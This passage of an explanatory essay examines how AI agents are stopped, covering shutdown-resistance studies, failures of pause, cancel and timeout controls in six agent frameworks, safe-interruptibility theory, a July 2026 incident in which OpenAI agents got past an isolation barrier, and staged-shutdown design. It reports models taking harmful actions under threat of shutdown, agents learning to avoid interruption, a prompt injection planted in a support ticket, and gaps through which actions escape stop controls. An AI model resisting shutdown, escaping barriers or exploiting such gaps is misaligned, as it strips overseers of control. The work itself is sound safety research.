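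The shutdown figure is therefore lower than the others, but still substantial. It also counts harmful actions under threat of shutdown, not refusals to stop, so it can't be compared with the rates that Biyani and colleagues report. Chen and colleagues think it is probably lower because developers have paid attention to shutdown in safety training. If so, training also reduces resistance, at least in situations that resemble the training. It would still be unclear whether a trained aversion is general, which Thornley doubts. Changing the wording of instructions had little effect by itself in the same study. An instruction to avoid anything legally or ethically doubtful prevented risky actions in about 8 per cent of GPT-4.1's runs but introduced new ones in another 5 per cent.

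### What would settle the matter

A decisive test would run current models live on long tasks and order them to stop while they still had something to lose. The order would arrive where the agent normally reads instructions, with proof of who sent it, and forged orders would be mixed in to catch agents that obey a stop order from anyone. The agent would also need a real opportunity to interfere with the switch or put off the person holding it. Biyani and colleagues suggest this as the next step, along with testing models deliberately trained to have bad goals.

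The transcripts would have to look like ordinary use. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 took risky actions in 18.75 per cent of scenarios when the prompt described them as simulated and 21.25 per cent when it described them as real. The gap is small, but a gap in this direction would make the model look safer in a test than in real use.

The test would also have to be large. If a model has no failures in n independent trials, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Fable 5 had no failures in roughly 3,000 responses from developer sessions, which would put its rate below about 0.1 per cent if the responses were independent. But they came from only 50 sessions, each used about 60 times, and responses within a session are likely to resemble one another. Applying the rule to sessions instead of responses shows only that Fable 5 would fail at least once in fewer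 than about 6 per cent of similar sessions. Lowering that bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 separate sessions without a failure.

If a model passed a test like that under ordinary wording, its owner could reasonably rely on asking it to stop in similar work. If it kept working after reading a clear, verified order but left the switch alone, it would need more training on priorities. Interfering with the switch would be much more serious, particularly if the model did so more often when it had more to lose. The experiments so far cannot distinguish these outcomes for the newest models, because the test of newer models, unlike those of older ones, gave them no chance to interfere.

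## Do the stop controls in agent software stop the agent's actions?

An owner who can't rely on a model to obey a stop order can put the stop in the harness instead. Most developers build a harness on a framework, a software library that supplies the agent's loop and some controls: an approval step that pauses a run until a person decides, a command that cancels a run, and time limits. Munirathinam's interceptor, a small addition to the loop, can prevent the next action, but it doesn't stop an action that is already running, waiting in a queue, or running on another branch of the same run.

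In tests in 2026, all six of the widely used open-source agent frameworks examined let at least one action take effect while the run was supposedly paused, cancelled or out of time.

### What the controls seem to promise

The names and documentation of these controls suggest four rules, which the tests took as their standard:

1. While a person is deciding, no action that ought to wait for the decision takes effect.
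2. If the person says no, the action never takes effect.
3. When a paused run resumes, each action happens at most once.
4. Nothing takes effect after a cancellation or a timeout.

The six frameworks were LangGraph (version 1.2.7), its JavaScript counterpart LangGraph.js (1.4.7), CrewAI (1.15.1), LlamaIndex Workflows, the Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. They schedule work in several ways, so a failure they share is unlikely to be one team's mistake.

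The basic tests replaced the AI model with a script that requested the same actions every time. A live model's requests vary between runs, so a test might pass only because the model didn't request the action that would have exposed a problem. With a script, any failure comes from the framework. A script can't show how often real agents get into these situations, so measuring that took separate experiments.

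### Four failures

Suppose a customer-service agent decides to refund an order and e-mail the customer about it. Its owner has set refunds to require approval.

1. The model requests the refund and the e-mail in the same reply.
2. The framework starts both, on separate branches.
3. The refund branch reaches the approval step and pauses.
4. The e-mail branch has no approval step, so it sends the message.
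5. The framework hands control back to the owner's program, which asks a person about the refund.
6. The person says no, but the customer already has an e-mail promising the money.

In every failing test, the second action finished before the framework returned control, so nobody could have answered the approval request in time to stop it. All five frameworks that offer an approval step before actions behaved this way. CrewAI avoided this failure only because it has no such step. Its human review comes after a tool has run.

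The approval step does hold back actions on its own branch. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, none of the 363 actions placed behind an approval step ran before the decision, while all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause. Whether this breaks a promise is arguable, because the owner in the example could have put e-mails behind the approval step too. But someone who sees that a run is "paused" will reasonably assume it isn't sending e-mail.

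Another failure is that a resumed run can repeat actions it has already taken. According to its documentation, LangGraph restarts a paused step from the beginning. If the step charges a customer's card and then asks for permission to ship the goods, granting permission makes it charge the card again. LlamaIndex Workflows, the Microsoft framework and the OpenAI kit avoid this by saving completed work.

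Cancellation fails for a different reason. Many tools are ordinary functions that occupy the program until they finish, so a framework runs them on a worker thread, a separate line of execution inside the same program. When a person cancels, the framework stops waiting for the thread and reports that the run is over. The thread keeps running, so an e-mail it was due to send still goes out a few seconds later. This happened in all five Python frameworks. Three of them cancelled cleanly when the tool used Python's asynchronous style, in which a function regularly hands control back. LangGraph.js did not cancel asynchronous tools cleanly, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt a pending operation of that kind. Two tools that do the same job can therefore respond differently to the same cancel button, and the user cannot tell which one will stop.

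A timeout can fail in the same way, with a clock in place of the person. The program reports that time has run out, and the action takes effect afterwards. This may be worse than a late cancellation, because people often respond to a timeout by trying again. The frameworks differed most on this test:

| Framework | Acts beside a paused approval | Repeats an action on resume | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a timeout |
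|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on worker threads | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on worker threads | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on worker threads | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on worker threads | No |
| CrewAI | Has no such step | Not tested | Yes | Reports the timeout only after the action |

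LangGraph and the Microsoft framework had no time limit for a whole run, so the tests imposed one from outside. The OpenAI kit has the most sensible approach, because it doesn't allow a time limit on a tool that it couldn't interrupt. CrewAI keeps the caller waiting past the deadline until the tool has finished, so its report is accurate, but the time limit doesn't stop the tool.

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) used documentation and released code to compare the stop controls of seven frameworks and protocols, including later releases of LangGraph and CrewAI. It also found that stopping work already under way is mostly cooperative, and that only killing a process is forced. Microsoft's AutoGen, for example, kills the processes in which it executes code, but lets an ordinary synchronous tool finish.

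Switching to sturdier infrastructure solves only part of the problem. Temporal, an engine for long-running business processes, records each completed action so that a restart doesn't repeat it. In the same tests, it didn't repeat actions, but it still ran them while an approval was pending and after cancellations and timeouts. Temporal's documentation does describe its cancellation as cooperative.

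### How often agents hit the approval gap

The approval failure can occur only when a model requests a consequential action together with something else. In ten tasks written to make this possible, GPT-4o did so in 14 per cent of runs, Llama 3.3 70B in 8 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2 per cent. DeepSeek V4-flash never did. Rates varied widely between tasks, and on one clean-up job GPT-4o combined requests in this way 75 times in 100.

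Four models then worked through the three most troublesome tasks on a live copy of LangGraph. In 215 of 1,200 runs, a consequential action took effect while the approval was pending: 133 for GPT-4o, 56 for Llama, 26 for Claude and none for a DeepSeek model. This happened in every run where the model made the risky combination of requests. That result is weak evidence about the models, because the test workflow put the approval step and the consequential action on separate branches. How often the models made such requests is more informative.

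Models paired consequential actions with harmless lookups far less often in ordinary work. On τ-bench, a standard benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service, GPT-4o and Claude made 71 sets of requests that included a consequential action, and none of those sets also included a harmless lookup. The models generally looked things up before acting. GPT-4o requested two consequential actions at once in 9 of its 52 sets, and Claude never did.

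This caution seems to depend on the task. When a task had two independent consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can provoke the same behaviour. After researchers planted an instruction in a support ticket, GPT-4o requested a refund alongside its lookups in 95 of 100 runs, while Claude did so in 7 and Gemini in none.

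The approval gap, in which an action goes ahead while its owner is still deciding whether to approve it, looks severe but uncommon. Thirteen public bug reports describe problems with parallel approvals, repeated actions or cancellation, but none describes this failure. Nobody has measured its rate in real deployments, and developers have since released newer models.

The cancellation failure, by contrast, doesn't require an unusual request from the model. Someone only has to press Stop while a blocking tool is running, which is when a person in Yue's position would press it.

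### A gate outside the framework

The researcher who ran these tests also built a repair, a small program called SoundGate that runs separately from the framework. Each tool must ask it for permission immediately before acting, and so before the action's commit point. The request names the run and the action and states whether the action needs approval. The gate goes through these checks in order:

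1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action in this run, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action and records that it did so.

A tool on a leftover thread can keep computing after a cancellation, but the first check blocks it when it tries to send its e-mail. The second check blocks a repeated card charge because it has the same name as the original. If the harness creates a new name each time it repeats an action, the gate can't detect the repeat and the customer is charged twice.

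In the refund example, the gate holds the e-mail only if the owner has marked e-mails as needing approval. Unmarked actions continue. An owner who forgot to put an approval step before e-mails could just as easily forget to mark them. The gate's advantage over an approval step is that it holds a marked action even if the request comes from a parallel branch, a resumed step or a thread that should have ended.

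When every consequential action was marked and routed through the gate, no such action went through before a decision in any of the 1,200 live runs. In 20 retail episodes from τ-bench, the gate also released all 20 legitimate changes, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. The episodes typically lasted more than half a minute. The delay rises to roughly 10 milliseconds if the gate saves every decision to disk before responding, so that a crash can't erase a cancellation.

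The decision logic is small enough to verify, as Anderson wanted of a reference monitor. Computer-checked proofs show that the rules hold in a mathematical model of the gate for any number of runs and actions. An exhaustive search of a smaller version covered about 75 million states and found no violation. The proofs do not cover the running program line by line, but the program and the model agreed on all 12 million random operations used to compare them. This work exposed two bugs, one of which could have released a held action twice if a tool submitted it again with the approval flag switched off.

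All of these guarantees depend on complete mediation, which means that every action affecting the outside world goes through the gate. Connecting a tool to the gate takes 22 lines of Python, but the owner has to find every tool that can affect the outside world, and any tool they miss acts unchecked. On Linux, the owner can block tools' network connections to everything except the gate, so that a missed tool produces an error the first time somebody uses it. The owner must then provide a trusted route out for the actions that the gate releases. Tools that act through shared files or other local programs need further restrictions.

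The gate has limits even when mediation is complete. An action released just before a cancellation still goes ahead. If a payment is authorised first and collected later, blocking the collection doesn't cancel the authorisation. The gate can't detect whether the person approving an action has been misled. Like Tallam's monitor, it fails closed, so every consequential action waits while the gate is down. The tests covered only frameworks that people can run themselves, not the closed services on which companies host agents for their customers.

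### Why engineers let work finish

An immediate halt can also do damage, and framework developers have reasons to let running work reach a convenient stopping place. The open-source framework Eino lets its users choose when to stop an agent. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes immediate cancellation, meant for emergencies, and cancellation at two *safe points*, after the current model call or after the current tool calls.

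Waiting for the model gives the owner a complete response instead of a fragment that the provider may still charge for. Waiting for the tools lets them finish their actions, so the stop doesn't, for example, interrupt a payment halfway. Eino can also save the run's state when it stops, so the agent can continue later without the owner paying for the same calls again.

Other work runs on somebody else's machine, where the harness can't interrupt it. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a server should stop working on a cancelled request but may ignore the cancellation if the request can't be cancelled. The cancellation may also arrive after the work is done. For long jobs such as training a model, the server must acknowledge the cancellation but doesn't have to stop. When a request takes too long, the July version of the Model Context Protocol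 (2026) advises the sender to cancel it and stop waiting, which frees the sender but doesn't confirm that the work has ended.

Forcibly stopping code can cause problems even inside one program. Python has no safe way to kill an arbitrary thread, which might be halfway through changing data that other threads use. The usual alternative is a cancellation token, a flag that a long-running tool checks from time to time. The official Ruby library for the Model Context Protocol works this way and does not forcibly end a tool's code. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that passes tokens to the tools that support them, but it is unclear what happens with tools that don't.

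This cooperation differs from the kind that corrigibility researchers want, because a tool that checks a flag is ordinary code that a developer can test. Stopping at a safe point is therefore enforced on the model, even though it relies on the tool. Waiting for a safe point is reasonable when an interruption would leave something half done, but that doesn't justify telling the user that work has stopped while it is still going on.

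An agent may never reach a safe point, for instance because a tool has hung. CloudWeGo therefore advises developers always to set a time limit, after which the cancellation becomes immediate. Sending SIGTERM and then SIGKILL is the same compromise. One of CloudWeGo's examples allows five seconds. An agent wrongly deleting two e-mails a second would delete about ten more in that time, which most owners could tolerate. If each action were a bank transfer, five seconds might be far too long. The time limit should depend on how much harm the agent can do each second and how much harm a half-finished action would do, so one setting for every tool is unlikely to be right.

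### Child processes

Ending a run doesn't necessarily end the programs it started. ConnectOnion's *Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation* describes a test in which an operator approved a 120-second wait command and then pressed Stop. The screen promptly showed the command as interrupted, but the shell and the waiting program it had launched were still running on the host computer. The harness had stopped waiting for the result without ending either process.

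ConnectOnion's repair starts each hosted command in its own process group, because the programs a shell launches can keep running after the shell is killed. When a user presses Stop, the harness sends SIGTERM to the whole group, waits briefly, and sends SIGKILL to whatever is left. The developers also changed the test, which now checks with the operating system that the launched program has gone instead of relying on the message on the screen. Commands that run locally, outside the hosted service, keep the old behaviour. A program can also avoid the signals by starting its own session, which takes it out of the process group. Shutting down a container or virtual machine is a more reliable way to stop a program, because it ends everything inside.

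*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports a similar fault in Crewroom, a harness that Joshi built. When someone interrupted a 30-second command in single-run mode, Crewroom immediately reported that the command had been "aborted before completion". In all three trials, the command still ran to the end and took effect. The program then exited with the code that signals success. A model that receives such a false report may repeat the completed action.

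Joshi proposes a stricter meaning for Stop. No new tool or model request may start, open approval questions must close, any helper agents must stop, and the model must later receive a true account of what happened. If an approval question stayed open, a late click on it could start an action after the stop. Crewroom passed its tests on the first three points and failed on the fourth. In Eino, by contrast, sub-agents used as tools keep running after the main agent is cancelled, unless the developer asks for them to stop too.

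### Queued and downstream work

Ably's *Stop vs disconnect* explains that in many web applications, the stop button only closes the browser's connection to the server. The server is often designed to keep working after the connection closes, so that a user whose connection drops can come back and find the answer. Because the server cannot distinguish a deliberate stop from a dropped connection, it often keeps working after a deliberate stop too.

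The remedy is an explicit stop request. It must also handle queued jobs, either by cancelling them or by setting a flag that they check. The request must name the run it is meant to stop, because a delayed request might otherwise end a newer run that the user wants. Ably sells a service that handles this, but concedes that a developer who needs only a stop button can use a simpler request of this kind.

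An essay on the engineering site tianpan.co suggests a more general safeguard, in which a tool prepares its action, then checks that it still has the user's permission before committing it. A message that was waiting in a queue when the user pressed Stop would fail this check. SoundGate applies much the same principle, and both safeguards work only for tools that make the check.

When several agents work together, clearing the queue may stop almost no harmful actions. Zhan and colleagues studied what happens after one agent's faulty output has reached others. Across their test workflows, 76 harmful actions were still preventable when a late alarm went off, but agents had issued only one of them. The other 75 would come from work that had not yet started, so they were not in the queue to be cancelled.

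In one test by Zhan and colleagues, a planning agent gave a smart-home assistant a corrupted schedule. The alarm came after the assistant had read the schedule, so blocking the planner's output still let through 13 wrong lamp commands per run. Blocking every device command stopped those, but it also stopped an unrelated automation that was working properly. Their system, Airlock, records which agent has read what and restricts only the agents that the bad data has reached. It blocked all the wrong lamp commands without affecting the other automation.

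But Airlock couldn't repair the assistant. With the bad schedule in the assistant's memory, Airlock could either silence it or let it keep giving tainted answers. Airlock also needs its records to arrive promptly. In a stress test with 63 agents, they arrived tens of seconds late, and harmful actions got through after the alarm in 21 of 22 runs.

### Undoing what the agent has done

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Some frameworks offer a rollback, but it restores the harness's own records. Zhan and colleagues note that LangGraph can return a workflow to an earlier state and run the later steps again. This doesn't retrieve an e-mail that the agent has sent, and rerunning the steps could send a second one.

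Designers of distributed databases faced this problem long ago, when a transaction across several systems failed partway. They used compensation, in which the developer writes a second action for each step to make up for the first. The tianpan.co essay applies this to agents by sorting tools into three classes. A *reversible* action can be cleanly undone, as when a new draft is deleted. A *compensable* action can't be undone but can be offset by another, such as refunding a charge or sending a correction. An *irreversible* action can't be undone or offset, so the harness should ask for approval first.

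The person who connects a tool to the agent has to do this sorting and write the compensating actions, because a model with access to 50 tools can't be relied on to work out how to reverse the effects of each one. Compensating actions can also fail. The bank may decline the refund, or the customer may already have acted on the first e-mail. The harness then has to track the unfinished compensating actions, retry them, and eventually pass them to a person.

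All of this requires a reliable record of what happened. The model's own account is not reliable enough, since Yue's agent "remembered" a rule that had probably left its context. Joshi's rule is to log each action with outside effects before it starts, and to log its result before anyone sees it. If the harness crashes in between, the log shows an action with no result. The harness should then report the outcome as unknown and advise checking before repeating the action, because an e-mail, for example, may or may not have been sent. A user who presses Stop also needs to know what the agent finished, what is still in progress, and what can be undone.

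The owner also has to decide what carries out the repairs. A gate that has cancelled a run will refuse all of that run's later actions, including a refund meant to correct a mistake, so the repairs need their own run and permissions. Fixed code is safer for this job than the agent that somebody just had to stop. For Yue's inbox, a short script could have read the log of trashed and archived messages and moved each one back.

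## Does an imposed halt make the agent's willingness unnecessary?

Even if an owner has repaired every fault in the harness and can halt an agent at any moment, the halts may still change how the agent learns to behave. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) assumes a working halt and examines what the agent learns from it. The paper considers reinforcement learning agents, which try actions, receive rewards, and gradually come to choose the actions that bring more reward.

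### What a robot learns from being stopped

An agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. Orseau and Armstrong model a halt as a temporary replacement of that policy. While the halt lasts, the machine follows an interruption policy, π_INT, which might make it stand still or back away from a cliff. Their *interruption operator* combines the two:

INT_θ(π)(a | h) = θI(h) × π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θI(h)) × π(a | h)

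The left-hand side is the probability that the machine takes action *a* after history *h*, everything it has done and observed so far. I(h) ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the history calls for a halt. For example, it could be 1 once a person has pressed a button. θ limits the probability that the halt then takes effect.

An agent has *safe interruptibility* if halts do not permanently affect what it learns. More exactly, for any halts, the designers must be able to raise θ towards 1 over time so that the agent's own policy ends up as good as the best policy for a world with no further halts. Orseau and Armstrong compare the two policies in the situations that the interrupted agent reaches.

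Whether an agent has this property can depend on a small detail of how it learns. In a version of their warehouse example, a robot gets a reward of 1 for staying inside to sort boxes. Going outside earns no reward but leads to a job worth 1.6. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it back inside, so it gets 0 instead. Each outing is a separate episode, and later rewards count as much as immediate ones.

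Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move that estimate towards a target made up of the reward just received, r, and the value of an action in the next situation, s′:

- **Q-learning** uses r + max Q(s′, a′), the value of the *best* action available next.
- **Sarsa** uses r + Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the machine *actually* takes next.

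The robot's best action outside is to do the job, so Q-learning gives going out a value of 0 + 1.6 = 1.6. That is more than the 1 for staying inside, so the robot goes out. Sarsa averages over what actually happened, including the times when a person carried the robot home, and gives going out a value of 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.8. The Sarsa robot therefore stays inside, having learned to avoid interruption without touching a switch.

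Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change. When a halt imposes an action, the robot updates its estimate using an action drawn from its own policy rather than the imposed one. The estimated value of going outside then returns to 1.6, apart from the effect of occasional random exploration.

Q-learning is immune only if the robot's records show the halt as an action somebody imposed on it. If they show instead that the robot chose the job and got 0, Q-learning will treat the halt as part of the environment and will also arrive at 0.8. Whoever builds the stop must therefore make sure the learning software can recognise it.

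Immunity also has drawbacks. While the halts continue, the Q-learning robot averages a reward of 0.8 per outing when it could have received 1 indoors. The owner may accept that, but the robot also learns nothing from the person's decision to stop it, which in the off-switch game is evidence that the action was a bad one. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already written the right reward function, so their robot doesn't need this evidence. If the reward function is wrong, the robot may keep making the same mistake, and people will have to stop it every time.

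The proof also requires the button to fail sometimes, because the robot must keep trying every action to learn properly, and it can't if people always stop it in the same place. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the probability θ that the button works can be 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a situation, so the button still fails one time in ten after 100 visits and one time in a hundred after 10,000. Replacing the numerator of 1/√n with a smaller constant lowers these failure rates but doesn't eliminate them. Such failures are tolerable in a simulator, but not when a real robot is near a cliff.

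### Two cars on a narrow road

The problem gets harder when several agents learn side by side. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both earn rewards for arriving quickly and lose a little for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore earns more reward by tailgating, and learns to do it.

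In a hypothetical example, Adam's brake still works perfectly, but he is afraid to use it, even when his car is going too fast on a snowy road. No improvement to the brake would fix this, because the cars have changed what happens to a person who uses it.

Giving each car a learning rule that is safe for a single agent doesn't solve this, since Bob's car learns from halts that happen to Adam's. El Mhamdi and colleagues also had to replace the definition. The best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, so "as good as the best policy" no longer has a fixed meaning. Their version, *dynamic safe interruptibility*, has two conditions:

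- Halts must not prevent the agents from trying every combination of actions in every situation, again and again.
- What an agent learns from a given step must not depend on how often halts take effect.

Q-learning can meet the second condition if every agent can see what all the others do, because forced braking shows up as an action of Adam's car. If each agent sees only its own actions, Q-learning fails even in very simple games, because the agents then learn to expect the others' interrupted behaviour as if it were normal. El Mhamdi and colleagues add a signal that marks interruptions, so that the agents can discard the affected observations. They prove that the remaining observations follow the same probabilities as they would without halts.

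That remedy requires the substrate to carry out each halt and also report it reliably to the learning software. El Mhamdi and colleagues write that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". The 2026 tests of agent frameworks suggest this was optimistic, but they were right that a working switch leaves the learning problem unsolved.

### Planning around a halt

These results concern what an agent learns from halts. They don't cover an agent that understands a halt and plans around it, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that such planning can make the property fail. In their example, one job gives a reward of 1 per step but exposes the agent to halts, and another gives 0.9 with no halts. Each reward counts half as much as the one before it. Without halts, the first job is worth 2 and the second 1.8. Once the halt works at least half the time, the first job is worth at most 1.75. An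 agent that takes the halts into account therefore chooses the second job, where nobody ever interrupts it.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an idealised agent, one that can learn any environment with computable, deterministic rules but that no real computer could run, can have a weaker form of safe interruptibility. In this form, the agent's shortfall from the best policy disappears on average over time. They offer this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would have to resist being shut down. The counterexample is fair, but it depends on the agent planning as if no halt will come. A language model may read about the halt in its instructions, so its designers can't assume it will plan that way.

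Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action, can easily be made safely interruptible. This matters because developers commonly train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, a type of policy search. These methods make a model more likely to repeat attempts that scored well. If an interrupted attempt scores 0, the warehouse robot averages 0.8 for going out and 1 for staying in, so training makes it go out less often, as Sarsa does. In a language model, the same effect might favour finishing a job before anyone can object. That could be one source of the behaviour Munirathinam saw in GPT-4o, but this is conjecture, because those experiments did not examine how the model was trained.

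Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted attempts from the training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own. For instance, if people always stop the robot when it rains, only outings on dry days remain in the data, and the robot learns nothing about what rain would do to it.

Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 corrigibility paper, summarises another approach in *Interruptibility*, roughly as treating an interrupted agent as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. Many policy-gradient methods change a model according to the difference between the actual and the expected reward. Under this rule the difference is zero, so the interrupted attempt doesn't change the model. This gives the agent no reason to avoid halts, but for such methods it has much the same effect as deleting the attempt, so the bias comes back.

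### How much a barrier can carry

The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 got past their barrier, so a supporter of enforcement can't dismiss an agent's lessons and plans by assuming that the barrier will hold.

Nobody had ordered those agents to stop, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test, so the incident is weak evidence about shutdown resistance. It is better evidence that a developer can overestimate a barrier, since OpenAI had considered the environment highly isolated. OpenAI (2026) concluded that it needed to strengthen its models' alignment as well as its protections and monitoring, so it did not think a better barrier would be enough.

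An agent's willingness to stop matters even when a barrier enforces the halt. Suppose a barrier defeats 999 out of every 1,000 attempts to get past it. An agent that tries once by accident gets through with probability 0.1 per cent. If an agent makes 1,000 independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because a program either has a particular hole or doesn't, and retrying a spot without one achieves nothing. But an agent that keeps trying *different* things is searching for a hole. A willing agent doesn't search for one, and even a modest barrier can be enough for an agent with little reason to resist, as in Holtman's and Thornley's proposals.

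*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that its models might act on goals nobody intended. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the company's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

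Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The judgement is therefore an informed opinion about one company, and other developers' safeguards may be better or worse.

Anthropic's claims also suggest that barriers work less well against unwilling models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophic harm as "likely to be mitigated" if it comes from misalignment that Anthropic knows about, or from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. If the hidden misalignment pervades a model's behaviour, the report rates mitigation as only "somewhat likely". Anthropic considers severe misalignment of this pervasive kind very unlikely, so its case for low risk depends on the model's disposition as well as on the safeguards around it.

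It is unwise to depend for long on an agent's limited capabilities. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied partly on the limits of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. By November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic itself says that capabilities could change suddenly as models grow. A barrier may have held so far because agents were not yet good enough to defeat it.

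### What a forced halt cannot supply

Even a halt that no agent could defeat would leave some problems unsolved. For example, a process plant has to shut down its parts in the right order, which Perez calls a sequenced shutdown. In a reactor where chemicals give off heat as they combine, cutting all the power stops the cooling pumps and the stirrer, but the chemicals already inside go on reacting. The reaction speeds up as the mixture gets hotter, and the pressure may rise until the vessel vents its contents or bursts. A safer sequence shuts off the feed first and keeps the cooling running until the reaction has died down.

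Engineers can fit feed valves that spring shut and cooling valves that spring open when the power fails, so that even an abrupt halt begins with the right steps without the operators' help. Similarly, a database can automatically discard a half-complete change. The substrate can supply an orderly stop by itself if its designers know in advance what an orderly stop involves.

An imposed halt during open-ended work often leaves temporary changes in place. Suppose an agent has switched off a company's backups while it moves files between servers, and plans to switch them on again at the end. A halt partway through leaves the backups off. Nothing in the operating system marks that setting as temporary, and the company may not notice until it needs a backup.

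The halted agent also leaves no account of its unfinished work. A log would contain the command that turned the backups off, but not the plan to turn them back on, which may exist only in the model's context. Munirathinam's halt notice included a request for the agent to report what it had done, but the interceptor that enforced the halt prevented the model from doing so.

After an imposed halt, an owner can still find out some of what the agent left unfinished. If the harness saved the conversation, the owner can give it back to the model, without tools, and ask what remained to be done. An honest agent is more useful for this than one that is merely obedient, but its answer would still need checking against the log, since models can give plausible but false accounts of things no longer in their context.

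A halt also doesn't restrain an agent until somebody uses it, and before then the harm depends on what the agent chooses to do within its permissions. Permissions and speed limits narrow those choices, but an agent that is allowed to send e-mail can still send the wrong e-mail. An agent can also affect how soon people notice a problem. The agent that deleted 120 messages in the minute before its owner halted it would have deleted 172,800 at the same rate if it had hidden the deletions for a day, even if the halt still worked perfectly.

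A reliable enforced halt makes some agents' willingness to stop almost irrelevant. An agent that reads public web pages and drafts summaries leaves nothing dangerous half done, so its owner can kill it at any time and lose only a draft. Willingness matters more when an agent can change things that other people depend on, especially if only the agent knows how to leave them in order.

### Combining a request with enforcement

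Operating systems already combine the two kinds of stop when a polite SIGTERM comes before an unconditional SIGKILL. A fuller version for agents could have five stages:

| Stage | What rests on the agent | What rests on the substrate |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Noticing the order and starting no new work | Delivering the order, checking who sent it and blocking new tasks |
| Grace period | Finishing or reversing the current step and writing a handover note | Timing the period and allowing only the actions needed to wind down |
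| Enforcement | Nothing | Ending processes, revoking credentials and cancelling queued work |
| Verification | An honest note, which people treat as a lead to check | Evidence from outside the agent about what has ended and what took effect |
| Restart | Nothing | Keeping the agent off until an authorised person resets it |

The grace period before a halt requires the most from the agent, which has to take the coming halt into account when it tidies up, without treating it as something to avoid. Safe interruptibility does not provide this. Orseau and Armstrong raise the case of a robot that people interrupt for an hour at two o'clock every night. They want the robot to prepare for the interruption as well as not resist it, and they think this may need a completely different solution. An agent that acts as if no halt will ever come has no reason to switch the backups on again five minutes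 beforehand. Utility indifference has a similar gap, since an indifferent agent gives up nothing to make a later shutdown go well.

How willing an agent must be for a grace period to be worthwhile depends on what the time could cost. Let D be the damage from an abrupt halt, and H the extra harm that an uncooperative agent could do before the time runs out. Suppose that the agent cooperates with probability p, in which case it does no harm and leaves everything in order. If it doesn't cooperate, the owner suffers both H and D. The expected loss with a grace period is (1 − p)(H + D), compared with D for an immediate halt, so the grace period is better when

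p > H/(H + D).

Suppose that an abrupt halt would leave a database in a state that costs $5,000 to repair, and that the grace period lasts ten seconds:

| Harm an uncooperative agent could do | H | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 a second, by making bank transfers | $100,000 | More than 95% |
| $100 a second, by corrupting records | $1,000 | More than 17% |
| $5 a second, after the substrate has restricted its permissions | $50 | More than 1% |

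The last row gives the best reason for combining the two approaches. If the substrate restricts the agent's permissions as soon as the request arrives, the owner can risk giving even an unreliable agent time to tidy up. But the agent must keep the permissions it needs to finish, such as access to the backup settings so that it can switch the backups on again.

The calculation omits the danger that advance notice could help an agent that is trying to escape or destroy evidence. When people suspect this, they should skip the request and halt the agent at once, accepting the damage D. The design therefore needs a way to enforce a halt without a prior request, and the agent must not be able to extend the notice period or block an immediate halt.

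Verification has to cover work outside the agent's own program, including child processes, queued jobs and requests that other companies' servers have accepted. Before the restart, somebody has to settle any outcome that is still unknown, or the agent might make the same payment twice.

The law gives little guidance on the last stage. Perez finds that none of the seven instruments with binding stop requirements fully specifies how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. Practice is slightly ahead of the law. Perez describes Fable 5's staged return as a structured reopening. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype that had taken part, and restricted researchers' access to it.

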